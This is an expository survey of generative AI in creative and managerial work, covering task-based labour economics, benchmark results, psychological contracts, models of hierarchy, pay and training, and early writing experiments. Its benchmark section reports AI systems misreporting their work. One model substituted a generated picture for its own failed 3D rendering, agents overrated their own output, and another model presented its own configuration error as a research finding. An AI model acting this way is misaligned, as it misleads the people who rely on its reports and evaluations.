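# Generative AI in creative and managerial work, and the changing terms between knowledge workers and employers

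## Creative and managerial work, and the unwritten terms of employment

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code on request. Its best-known form is the large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to continue or answer whatever a person types. Companies now use these systems to produce work they used to pay professionals for, such as advertising copy, illustrations, market analyses and first drafts of staff appraisals. Employers and professionals are therefore working out which tasks go to people and which to machines, and how this division affects pay, credit, training, autonomy and job security.

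The occupations most concerned are creative and managerial. Creative workers, such as copywriters, journalists, illustrators, graphic designers, animators and architects, produce new texts, images and designs for a living. Managers, from leaders of small teams to chief executives, are responsible for other people's work. Analysts and consultants fall somewhere between the two, since they write for a living and mostly advise managers. Economists call all of this non-routine cognitive work, meaning mental work that nobody can fully write down as rules.

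### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A job is a bundle of tasks, and discussions of machines and employment easily go wrong when they treat it as one thing. Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, define a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and distinguish it from a skill, which is a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. An employer can give one of those tasks to a machine without changing the job title, the salary or the employee's skills.

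The jobs of an advertising copywriter and the manager of an office team of about eight people, for example, each contain about ten tasks. Some consist mainly of drafting, some of generating ideas, and some of evaluating work, people or options.

| | Advertising copywriter | Team manager |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Writing headlines, body text and scripts; adapting an approved text to other formats; rewriting after the client's comments | Writing plans and budget requests; reporting the team's progress to senior managers |
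| Generating ideas | Thinking up campaign concepts; finding different angles on one selling point | Proposing new projects or ways of working; finding a way round an obstacle |
| Evaluating | Choosing which concept goes to the client; checking claims against the facts and the advertising rules | Reviewing the team's work; appraising people for pay and promotion; deciding what comes first |
| None of these | Questioning the client about the brief; researching the product and its buyers; presenting the work and arguing for it | Dividing work among the team; coaching; settling disputes |

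This sorting is rough, because rewriting involves a good deal of judgement and the copywriter in a small agency may also handle the accounts. But half of the copywriter's tasks are drafting or generating ideas, compared with four in ten of the manager's. The manager's other tasks rely heavily on judging and talking to people.

Automation means that a machine does a task in place of a person, while augmentation means that a person uses the machine to do the task faster or better. The same program can do either. A copywriter who asks a language model for twenty headlines and reworks the best is using it for augmentation, while a client who uses the model instead of hiring a copywriter is using it for automation.

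Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that generative AI could do or substantially speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. If a model could handle all the drafting and idea generation in the table and nothing else, the copywriter's exposure would be 50% and the manager's 40%, counting every task equally. Those figures would describe what is technically possible, but not whether the employer has bought the software, how much time the exposed tasks take, or whether the result is automation or augmentation.

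### Why earlier computers left this work alone

Word processors and spreadsheets helped copywriters and managers but took over very little of either job. Labour economists usually explain this with a framework from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003). In this framework, a task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line and much of a bookkeeper's calculating are routine. A task is non-routine if people do not understand its rules well enough to put them into code. Reading a scrawled cheque was non-routine in 2003, although most adults could do it easily. The paper quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi on this difficulty: "We can know more than we can tell." A copywriter can often see that one headline is better than another without being able to state the rule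 that makes it better.

Their model of the economy is short enough to give in full:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β, with β between 0 and 1

Q is output, R is routine labour, N is non-routine labour and C is computer capital. C is added to R because, by assumption, computers substitute perfectly for people in routine tasks. The equation includes no such substitute for N. One more unit of non-routine labour adds β × ((R + C)/N)^(1−β) to output, which rises as C grows. With β at one half, a fourfold increase in R + C doubles it. Cheaper computers therefore lower the wage for routine work and make people who solve problems, persuade and manage more valuable.

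Autor and colleagues found support for the model when they matched the US government's descriptions of what each occupation requires with samples of workers from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, labour shifted from routine tasks to non-routine analytic and interactive ones, mostly in the industries that computerised fastest. The shifts were small in the 1960s, before computers had spread. The model could account for 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that came from changes in tasks within occupations, which job titles don't show.

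This result assumes that computers can do only tasks whose rules someone has written down, and language and image models do not need written rules. Developers train a model on very large numbers of finished texts or pictures, adjusting its internal settings until its output resembles the examples. Finished copy contains some of the regularities that the copywriter could not put into words, so a model trained on it can pick up some of them. Autor and colleagues noted in a footnote that pattern-recognising programs such as neural networks were under development but had so far played little role in the computer revolution. Generative AI adds a machine term beside N for some tasks, and the equation then no longer guarantees that professionals gain.

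They note in another footnote that a machine can take over a task without reproducing everything a person does. Cash machines replaced much of the work of bank tellers, although they cannot verify a signature or make polite conversation. Similarly, a model that has never met the client may write usable product descriptions. Learning from examples probably works best where there are many finished examples, such as advertisements and reports. A manager's private conversation with an unhappy employee leaves hardly any record to learn from.

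### What current systems can do on real work

The most direct measurements use work that someone paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test built from 240 real freelance projects, in fields that include graphic design, animation, architecture, audio and data analysis. An AI agent, a model that can operate software and carry out many steps by itself, receives the client's brief and files and has to return the finished product. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each product with the one a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

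When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By the middle of 2026, Claude Fable 5, from the AI company Anthropic, had reached 15.8%. Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%, and Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which gives 21.3% for the company's Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Better models account for only part of the rise, because for the mid-2026 round the Center for AI Safety also gave its agents a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the first one's work until the second agent approved the work or the budget ran out.

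One project was close to a copywriter's work. The client supplied a recorded voiceover and wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The newer models' animations were visibly smoother and matched the sound better, but in mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety would not have accepted even Fable 5's version as finished work. The models' success also did not depend on how long a project had taken the human professional. They finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. An employer therefore cannot simply give the short tasks to the models and keep the long ones for staff.

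Automated evaluation lagged behind production. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to save the cost of human ones, tuned it on older models and then tested it on two newer ones. The judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges, and Opus 4.8's at 18.8%, compared with 8.3%, although it ranked the models in nearly the right order. Judging a design properly means opening the files in professional software and inspecting them. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own malformed 3D model, and a judge that looks only at the picture misses the substitution. The agents also tended to be overly optimistic about their own output and rarely looked at it critically, which is why the Center had added the second agent. Anyone who lets a model check its own draft has reason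 to expect the same problem.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested AI models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the October round tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders applied the standards that Epoch sets for employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leading models met 65% of the items on the grading lists, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output had an employee submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and worse on tasks that called for judgement. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of the house style but produced a cluttered chart, where Epoch's designer made a simple one. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low in a pilot experiment, so 22%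 of runs returned nothing, and then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

A second round followed in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again tested six models, and again none met the employee standard on any task. The six included the two top-ranked models on the group's own Epoch Capabilities Index.

Epoch's zero is compatible with Anthropic's 41.3% because the tests measure different things. The Remote Labor Index uses whole projects with complete briefs and compares the results with what one freelancer delivered. Epoch's tasks require the model to find out what the organisation wants, which employees learn over months. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A test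 that drops the tasks models can do will tend to show them failing. Epoch's results also come from one small research group. Neither test puts a model in charge of people, but models that help with the paperwork of managing are already on sale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists updating customer records, organising a calendar and drafting summaries among the things the model can do.

### Written and unwritten terms

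A written employment contract fixes pay, hours, notice and often the ownership of whatever the employee makes, but it tends to describe the work itself in a line or two. An employer who moves half of a copywriter's drafting to a language model may therefore change the job considerably without changing the contract, and the contract does not cover most of what the copywriter feels entitled to object to.

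Organisational psychologists usually call these unwritten terms the psychological contract. Denise Rousseau (1989), in *Psychological and Implied Contracts in Organizations*, defined it as an individual's belief that the individual and the organisation have obligations to each other. *Psychological Contracts* (Coyle-Shapiro and Parzefall, 2008) traces the term to Chris Argyris, who used it in 1960 for an implicit understanding between a group of workers and their foreman. Rousseau applied it to the individual employee's belief, which grows out of a promise the employee thinks the employer has made, openly or by implication. The employer need not share that belief. For example, a junior designer may remember a recruiter's remark about "growing into the role" as a commitment, and the recruiter may not remember it at all. Coyle-Shapiro and Parzefall add that these beliefs form early, partly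 before a person's first job, and are quite stable once formed. Researchers know little about what changes them. Software can alter the tasks in a job within weeks, so a gap between the work and employees' beliefs about it is likely.

A relational contract is an informal agreement that no court could enforce, but that both sides keep because they value their future relationship. For example, a manager lets a designer work in her own way, and the designer stays late before a launch, though either could stop. A relational contract requires two parties, while a psychological contract needs only one person who believes in it. Economists have built formal models of relational contracts, but the idea also has roots in law. In the UNSW BusinessThink interview *Denise Rousseau on understanding the psychological contract*, Rousseau recalls that a conversation with Ian Macneil, a legal scholar who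 wrote on relational contracts, helped to start her own work.

Coyle-Shapiro and Parzefall name job security, interesting work, career prospects, pay, training and autonomy as typical contents of the psychological contract, which includes what professionals believe they are owed. Five expectations bear most directly on generative AI, and research supports some of them better than others.

1. Discretion over how to do the work. This is the "autonomy" in Coyle-Shapiro and Parzefall's list. A copywriter expects to choose the angle and a manager expects to decide who does what. An instruction to start every draft from a model's version cuts into this expectation even if the duties on paper stay the same.

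2. Credit for the work. Their list does not include it, and the support is indirect. The psychologist Harry Levinson and his co-workers, who interviewed 874 employees for a book of 1962, widened the idea of the exchange to cover intangible returns as well as money, and recognition is a natural candidate. In creative trades a by-line or a portfolio also helps to win the next job. Coyle-Shapiro and Parzefall cite an argument from 1994 that self-serving biases lead people to overestimate their own contributions; a text that a person and a model wrote together gives that bias plenty of room.

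3. Training that leads to promotion. Coyle-Shapiro and Parzefall list career prospects and development opportunities separately, but for junior professionals they usually come together. The junior copywriter adapts approved texts to new formats, learns the trade by doing it, and expects to be choosing the concepts some years later. Adapting texts is also among the easier things to hand to a model.

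4. A share in the gains. Here the best support is the oldest. In the bargain that Argyris described, workers gave higher productivity and fewer grievances in return for acceptable wages and job security. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner argued in the same year that people feel a stronger duty to repay a benefit the more they value it. Neither argument yields a percentage, and it is far from obvious how much of a gain the employee has contributed when the employer pays for the software.

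5. Some security. Argyris's workers expected it, and it remains among the standard items. In her UNSW BusinessThink interview Rousseau describes the decline of long-term employment relationships, especially for skilled workers, and the rise of what she calls transitional employment, in which the employer invests little and leaves its promises unclear. She finds it more common in industries that are trying to replace skilled labour with technology and want to avoid commitments to people they do not expect to need.

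## Theory: how cheaper drafting and coordination change jobs, hierarchies and pay

Language models now do some non-routine work, so Autor and colleagues' equation no longer implies that professionals must gain, and economists have built models in which professionals can gain or lose. These economic models cover different decisions: which tasks a firm gives to software, how many people it puts under one manager, how it shares the proceeds with staff, and whether it keeps training beginners. Some of their predictions contradict each other, and in those cases data could show which are right.

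### Lost tasks, cheaper output and new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the standard model of automation in papers from 2018 onwards. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) summarises the model, in which production consists of many tasks and a firm gives each one to people or machines, whichever costs less. People lose the tasks that machines take over (the displacement effect). But the product also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it and the firm needs more people for the tasks they still do (the productivity effect). Over time, firms may also create new tasks in which people have the advantage.

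Suppose an agency earns 100 and spends it all on wages, divided equally among ten tasks. If AI takes over three tasks and revenue stays the same, the wage bill falls to 70, and revenue would have to reach 143 to restore it. If the agency also adds two new tasks for people, such as checking AI copy for factual errors, people do nine of twelve tasks and revenue of 133 is enough. Whether revenue grows that much depends largely on how far AI lowers costs. A tool that is barely cheaper than the people it replaces takes over as many tasks as one that is much cheaper, but attracts hardly any new customers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, and it is the worst case for staff.

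Researchers can measure the wage bill and labour's share of revenue, but new tasks are harder to see because employers often add them to existing jobs.

Professionals often decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) treats that decision as something like taking on a colleague who needs supervision, because every hour spent instructing the tool and checking its output comes out of the worker's own day. Suppose a copywriter can write four product descriptions an hour. If she can brief the AI and check its work for only three an hour, it doesn't help her, however fast it produces text. At six an hour, using the AI is faster than writing them herself, but she may still ignore it if her main difficulty is finding campaign concepts and she can't turn the time saved into better ones. Adoption then depends on the match between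 a person and a job, so an occupation's average exposure to AI will predict it poorly. Usage records could test this. The paper's model assumes that the worker maximises output, so it leaves out any conflict with the employer over who benefits.

### When losing one task ends a job

Whether a job survives the loss of a task depends on how much it costs the employer to separate that task from the rest. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. AI can help a person do both, or do one alone and leave the other to a person. If separating the tasks costs little, the bundle is weak, and the job narrows as AI takes over one task. If it costs a lot, the bundle is strong, and AI improves the work of a person who still sells the whole service.

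A narrower job can still employ as many people if demand grows enough. Suppose a campaign takes 40 hours of a copywriter's time, half of it drafting. AI does the drafting for almost nothing, and competition forces the agency to halve its price. If clients then buy twice as many campaigns, the agency needs as many hours of copywriting as before. If they buy only 50% more, it needs a quarter fewer. Garicano and colleagues find that AI replaces labour in weak bundles when demand is sufficiently inelastic, meaning that buyers respond little to a lower price.

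In *The task is not the job*, a Silicon Continent blog essay, Garicano names three things that keep a job's tasks bundled together. The first is unpredictable demand. If nobody can tell in advance which customer has the awkward problem, splitting the work between people and machines means constant hand-offs. His co-author Yanhui Wu spent time at a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used a specialised model for two years, where a senior manager thought switching between AI and people would require too much coordination. The second is spillover, where doing one task makes a person better at another. For example, a radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better. The third is measurement. If AI drafts something, a person signs it and it is wrong, banks, regulators and clients want someone to hold responsible.

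His examples are travel agents and accountants. Searching for flights and issuing tickets could easily be done without an agent, and employment at travel agencies is now more than 60% below its peak in the dot-com years. The agents who remain sell planning and advice, and average weekly earnings in the trade rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. A 2013 study put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94%, yet the United States employs 1.6 million of them. Official projections show their employment growing by 5% by 2034, while that of bookkeeping clerks falls by 6%.

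These cases fit the theory, but Garicano chose them knowing how they had turned out, and any job that survives looks like a strong bundle in hindsight. A proper test would rate how separable an occupation's tasks are before AI arrives, then track employment. The traits may also weaken at different speeds. Better models could handle more of the awkward cases, whereas legal responsibility changes only when lawmakers or courts change it. Garicano relies heavily on responsibility to argue that managers will remain. Contracts and procedures never cover everything, so someone has to decide which department loses out, and people accept the decision partly because they can blame or dismiss whoever made it. He thinks AI could acquire that authority in principle, but the institutions that gave it to human managers took centuries to build.

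Employers also group tasks into jobs in ways that save on hand-offs. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a broad job needs a more skilled worker, who is paid more, while narrow jobs need more coordination. If a worker of skill 3 has to wait through a hand-off that takes 3 units of time, the wait costs 9 units of wages, which may be reason enough to give both steps to one person. If AI does the first step and checking its output needs only skill 1, the same wait costs 3, and splitting the steps into two narrow jobs becomes more attractive.

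*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that AI can also change how tasks are grouped into jobs without automating any of them, if it helps people pass on the background to a piece of work. In the model, when AI does automate a task, strong bundling can protect the senior job while the junior role that used to do that task disappears.

### How many people one manager can lead

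A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to that manager. Garicano's model of 2000, the knowledge hierarchy, explains it by the scarcity of experts' time. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a version in which every piece of work brings a problem whose difficulty nobody knows beforehand. A worker with knowledge z, a number between 0 and 1, can solve the share z of all problems. Workers who get stuck ask a more knowledgeable "solver", who in a firm is usually their manager. Each question takes up a fraction h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. The span n that exactly fills the solver's time satisfies

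h × n × (1 − z) = 1

With h = 0.2 and z = 0.5, one solver can support 10 workers. If the solver's knowledge is 0.9, the team solves 90% of its problems and produces 9 units. The same eleven people working separately would produce 5.9, so the hierarchy adds 3.1 units. If the workers' knowledge rises to 0.75, they ask half as many questions, and the solver can support 20 of them.

Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents, all with the same knowledge, which any firm can rent. They assume computing power is plentiful compared with human time but there is always more work to do, so the rent of an agent equals what it could produce alone. Suppose the AI's knowledge is 0.5, the same as the human workers'. If the solver leads ten agents instead of ten people, the team still produces 9. The agents cost 5, so the firm can pay the solver 4, compared with the 0.9 the solver would produce alone. The least knowledgeable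 people lose, because they compete with the agents for routine work and the best solvers now lead agents instead of them.

Suppose instead that the AI's knowledge is 0.9. Ten people with knowledge 0.5 can then ask one AI solver for help and produce 9 units together. After spending 0.9 to rent the AI, the firm can pay each person 0.81, compared with the 0.5 each would produce alone. In this case the least and the most knowledgeable people both gain, and the weakest of the former solvers go back to routine work.

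Both results assume autonomous AI, which can do the work itself. If AI can only advise, the least knowledgeable workers benefit most, because it answers their questions without competing for their jobs. Total output, however, is lower than with autonomous AI. This could explain why studies of AI assistants often find the largest gains among weaker performers, while some broader employment studies find that AI favours the highly skilled. Ide and Talamàs note that most actual products fall between the two.

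The model assumes that work never runs out, which rules out unemployment. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) drops that assumption. When computing power exceeds the work available, the outcome depends on whether AI is autonomous. If it is, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. If every piece of work still needs a person, nobody loses their job, but wages become more equal because deep knowledge adds less. Firms can also create new work for AI by turning a vague need into a well-specified, checkable task. As long as this costs less than the AI's output is worth, computing power stays scarce and human time keeps its value. Epoch AI's difficulty in getting models to find out what the organisation wanted is a small example of that cost.

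#### AI that makes mistakes

In Ide and Talamàs's model, nobody has to check the AI's work. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, assume that AI makes plausible errors that people can detect only within their own field of knowledge. The firm then has to pay for checking, and the results depend on where in the organization it uses the AI.

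| Where the AI works | What it does | Knowledge the firm wants from juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Junior level, automation | Does the task; juniors check the output | More |
| Junior level, augmentation | Extends what juniors can do | Less |
| Expert level, automation | Answers juniors' questions before an expert does | Less |
| Expert level, augmentation | Helps experts answer faster | Less |

In all four arrangements, the span of control first narrows and later widens. When AI automates junior work, the firm soon needs fewer juniors but about as many experts to answer their questions. A department with 100 juniors and 10 experts might drop to 70 juniors and keep all 10 experts, so the span falls from 10 juniors per expert to 7. Later, better-qualified juniors pass fewer problems upwards, and if five experts are then enough, the span rises to 14. In the other three arrangements, the span narrows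 at first because the firm hires less knowledgeable juniors, who ask more questions. On this model, a firm that removes managers at the start would do so when it needs them most.

Several researchers have reported that junior employment fell while senior employment held up, and Xu and colleagues offer their model as an explanation. The model predicts this pattern only when AI automates work at the junior level. Testing the explanation would require data on how each firm uses AI, which hiring records do not include.

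#### A worked example: when does a layer disappear?

A management layer is one level of the reporting hierarchy between the front line and the chief executive. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, a paper by a Microsoft researcher, models AI that reduces the time a manager spends coordinating each subordinate. The largest team that a manager can handle is

S = (1 + γK) / (c0 + fγK)

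Here c0 is the share of a manager's time that each subordinate takes before the firm has any AI, K is the amount of AI, and γ measures how strongly AI reduces coordination time. The floor f is the share of time per subordinate that AI never saves, because some consequential decisions have alternatives that are hard to test beforehand. In Farach's newsroom example, AI can write up the routine news, but an editor must still decide whether to publish a disputed story. N workers need log N / log S layers, rounded up.

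The table shows this calculation for 1,000 workers, with c0 = 0.1 and γ = 1. The manager counts come from Farach's approximation for large firms, N / (S − 1).

| | No AI (K = 0) | K = 4, floor of 0.05 | K = 4, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's time per subordinate | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| Span of control | 10 | 16.7 | 50 |
| Layers | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Managers, approximately | 111 | 64 | 20 |

To run with two layers, the firm needs a span of at least 31.6, the square root of 1,000. A floor of 5% caps the span at 20, so the firm keeps its third layer however much AI it buys. It could drop that layer only if the floor were below about 3.2%. But even with a floor of 5%, the firm needs some 40% fewer managers, so counting only layers would miss most of the change.

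The floor also affects what managers earn. Under Farach's pay rule, a manager's pay rises with the number of subordinates raised to the power of labour's share of output, which Farach sets at 0.65 in the simulations. A manager who needs at least 2% of the day for each subordinate can eventually lead 50 people, and one who needs 4% can lead 25. The first would end up earning about 1.6 times as much as the second. If all managers have the same floor, AI creates pay gaps between them only temporarily, because the less skilled eventually reach the same limit as the more skilled.

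Farach acknowledges that the floors are assumptions and that the simulations are not evidence about firms. The pool of managers is also fixed, with no hiring or promotion. A benchmark of AI decision-making gives the idea some support. Models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available and 21.0% when it would emerge only after substantial further work. But the benchmark measures models' judgement in software and research projects, and it does not provide a value for f. A direct test would measure how long managers spend on decisions for each subordinate before and after a firm automates routine work.

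In Farach's model, managers' spans of control widen from the start because AI only saves managers time. Xu and colleagues predict that spans narrow first, because AI also creates questions to answer and work to check. Researchers could see whether the time saved or the added work is larger by tracking spans from the month a firm adopts AI. Studies that find fewer management layers after adoption do not settle the disagreement, since Farach's model allows for fewer layers at any stage and Xu and colleagues predict them later. Banerjee and colleagues also derive flatter hierarchies, but only if the firm can remove a layer without raising its costs, which comes close to assuming the result.

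Managers may also be worth more than tests of individual tasks suggest. *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper by Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), separates competence at tasks from the ability to help others work together. In its example, the best size of a firm is 1.75/(1 − y) − 1, where y is the average coordination ability of its members. Specialists with y = 0.75 do best in firms of six. Adding a coordinator who is poor at both writing and coding but has y = 0.97 raises the best size to seven. The coordinator would earn 0.70 alone but earns 2.41 in the firm, because everyone else becomes more productive. Imas, Koh and Legg admit that the formula is a little ad hoc. If AI ever reached a coordination ability above 1, output per worker would keep rising with size, and very large firms made up mostly of AI could displace human ones quite suddenly. Teams of AI agents still coordinate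 badly, which fits the continuing demand for experienced managers.

### How the two sides split the gain

None of the models so far lets a particular employee negotiate. Economists usually represent a pay negotiation with a formula that goes back to the mathematician John Nash:

wage = b + β(p − b − d)

The employee's work is worth p to the employer. The outside options b and d are what the employee and the employer would each get if they failed to agree. What remains after subtracting both is the surplus, and β is the share of it that goes to the employee. (It has nothing to do with the β in Autor and colleagues' equation.)

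Suppose a copywriter's work is worth 100, and she could earn 60 elsewhere and gets half the surplus. If the employer has no alternative, her wage is 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 80. If AI raises the value of her work to 120 and nothing else changes, her wage rises to 90. But if the same AI also lets the employer produce passable copy without a copywriter, and that fallback is worth 50, the surplus shrinks to 10 and her wage falls to 65, even though she is 20% more productive than before. A fallback worth 20 is enough to cancel the raise, and above 60 there is no surplus and the job ends. Her outside option can change too. If other agencies buy the same software and she could earn only 50 elsewhere, her wage drops to 60 when the employer's fallback is worth 50.

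EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes the same tension. Once full automation becomes credible, a worker's contribution may gain value while the firm's alternative to employing them also improves. The example shows why productivity figures alone cannot predict pay. But p and d are hard to observe, and the formula can fit either a raise or a cut after the event. Researchers could still test it by comparing wages between firms whose AI can only assist employees and firms whose AI could replace them. The formula predicts a smaller raise, or a cut, where replacement is possible.

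Employers also pay well to get effort that they cannot write into a contract. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, argue that AI can undermine this practice. Suppose satisfactory work takes a designer 10 units of effort and excellent work takes 15. A pay premium worth a little more than 5 units would make excellent work worthwhile for the designer. If AI cuts the effort to 2 and 10, the premium has to exceed 8. Some firms will find this too expensive and replace well-paid, demanding jobs with badly paid, undemanding ones, even where the good jobs created more value in total. Employees may adopt AI on their own even though both they and their employers end up worse off. The result depends on AI saving more effort on satisfactory work than on excellent work, which experiments can check task by task.

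In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm that automates harms other firms through the market for their products. Better bargaining inside a firm would not fix this, because neither the firm nor its staff has a reason to take that harm into account. Firms could in theory agree to automate less, but nearly all of them would have to join, and each does better by staying out while the rest hold back.

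### Promises that no court enforces

A good part of what professionals expect, such as a discretionary bonus or a promotion in three years' time, rests on a relational contract. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy were among the economists who worked out when a self-interested employer keeps such a promise. Jonathan Levin later gave a general condition, which *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) sets out:

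largest credible difference in bonus ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (s − s̄)

The value the two sides create together each year is s, and s̄ is what they would get in total if they separated. The weight δ, between 0 and 1, is how much next year's income counts compared with this year's. The condition means that an employer pays a promised bonus only if the future cooperation it would lose by breaking the promise is worth more than the bonus.

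Suppose δ is 0.8, so that δ/(1 − δ) is 4. If an editor and a publisher create 30 a year together and 20 apart, a bonus of up to 40 is credible, which is 4 times the difference. If AI raises the value they create apart to 27, because the publisher can get most of the editing done by software, the limit falls to 12. The editor then has reason to doubt larger promises, even if the publisher is as honest as before and the editor as good. If AI also raises the value of working together by 7, the limit stays at 40. Whether AI weakens informal promises therefore depends on whether it raises the value of the relationship as much as the value of the alternatives.

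Baker, Gibbons and Murphy pointed out in 1994 that good objective performance measures can have a similar effect. An employer who can fall back on a formula that works fairly well loses less by breaking an informal promise. Software that scores employees' work could provide such a formula.

Informal rewards also require the employer to see who deserves them. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) deals with research assistants, who work hard for a professor in the hope of a recommendation. If an assistant can produce a polished literature summary with AI and little thought, the summary no longer shows effort or talent. A professor who cares about reputation then sets tasks that AI cannot do and judges assistants on those. The same reasoning would apply to a junior copywriter's portfolio. It assumes that employers value effort and talent as well as output, which is plausible for someone they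 hope to promote but less so for a temporary contractor.

### Who pays for a beginner's training

Gary Becker observed that employers have a reason not to pay for training in skills that are useful everywhere, because a competitor may hire the employee away. According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, professional firms got round this by having juniors earn revenue for the firm while they learned. A law firm could bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour and recover the cost of training before the associate left.

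Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* examines what happens when AI does that work. Juniors have no money to pay for training and cannot credibly promise to pay later, so they can offer only their labour in return. "The currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing," Rayo says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). But AI may also make a fully trained person much more productive, which gives the firm more to teach and the advanced trainee more to contribute. The outcome depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.718), training is at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI.

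A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces X a year, the firm keeps everything a trainee produces, and both sides discount the future at rate r.

1. A trainee can leave at any moment and earn whatever she can already produce. She stays only if the full salary X at the end of training, discounted over the time remaining, is worth at least as much.
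2. So with T years of training ahead, the firm can teach her enough on the first day to produce X·e^(−rT), and more as the end comes nearer. If it taught her everything at once, she would leave.
3. Discounted to the first day, the firm earns T × X·e^(−rT) over the whole period. This is largest when T = 1/r, and at that length the trainee starts out producing X/e.
4. If AI does all work worth less than X/e, the firm loses nothing, because the trainee was never going to do that work. If AI can do more than that, the trainee has to start at a higher level, less knowledge remains for her to work for, and training gets shorter.

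With X = 100 and a discount rate of 20%, training lasts five years and the firm earns 184 from it. If AI can do work worth up to 50 a year, the ratio of X to the value of AI's work is 2, training lasts about three and a half years and the firm earns 173. If AI can do work worth up to 80 a year, the ratio is 1.25, training lasts just over a year and the firm earns 89. If seniors' teaching time costs 100, the firm trains people in the first two cases but stops in the third because the trainee's work no longer covers that cost, even though no one has broken a promise or become less generous.

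Training remains viable when the ratio is above the threshold, but it can also be viable below it. If AI can do work worth 80 but also doubles the output of a trained lawyer to 200, the ratio is 2.5 and the firm earns about 366, twice as much as before. Rayo describes a race between the floor, which is what AI produces alone, and the ceiling, which is what fully trained people produce with AI. A firm could estimate the ratio by comparing the two, and researchers could check whether firms with low ratios shorten their training or stop it. The model assumes that trainees have no other way to pay for training, and this is the assumption that policy could change. Rayo mentions government grants or loans, and contracts under which trainees accept lower pay for a long period afterwards, though both are costly. He prefers that universities teach general principles well enough for graduates to start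 above the level of the AI.

Training could get worse even if junior employment stays the same. In the model in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025), beginners acquire the skill of the expert they work with, and the best experts have more applicants than places. Beginners would pay for those places, but wages cannot fall below zero, so they can offer only their labour. When AI replaces part of that labour, the top experts take on fewer beginners, and the rest work with weaker experts. Suppose an expert with skill 100 trains two people instead of four, and the other two go to an expert with skill 50. All four still have jobs, and output is higher at first, but their average skill ends up at 75 instead of 100, so they have less to pass on when they train others.

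AI could also have the opposite effect if it saved the best experts so much supervision time that they took on more beginners in total. Ide thinks the early evidence points to displacement, but that evidence consists mostly of employment counts by age and occupation, which do not show who trains whom. Press reports suggest that some graduates now join smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them. Testing the model would require tracking which firms and mentors juniors end up with.

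## Controlled experiments on writing, design and generating ideas

Many of these economic models' predictions depend on how much AI improves a given task and whose work it improves most. Randomised experiments measure both. Researchers randomly choose who may use AI, so a difference in results too large to be chance comes from the AI rather than from the kind of person who likes using it. The best-known experiments on creative work used models released between 2022 and 2024, which are much weaker than current ones.

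### Professional writing in early 2023

For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 professionals online in January and February 2023, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each completed two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had to sign up for something. Professionals from the same occupations graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI, and writers earned a bonus for good grades.

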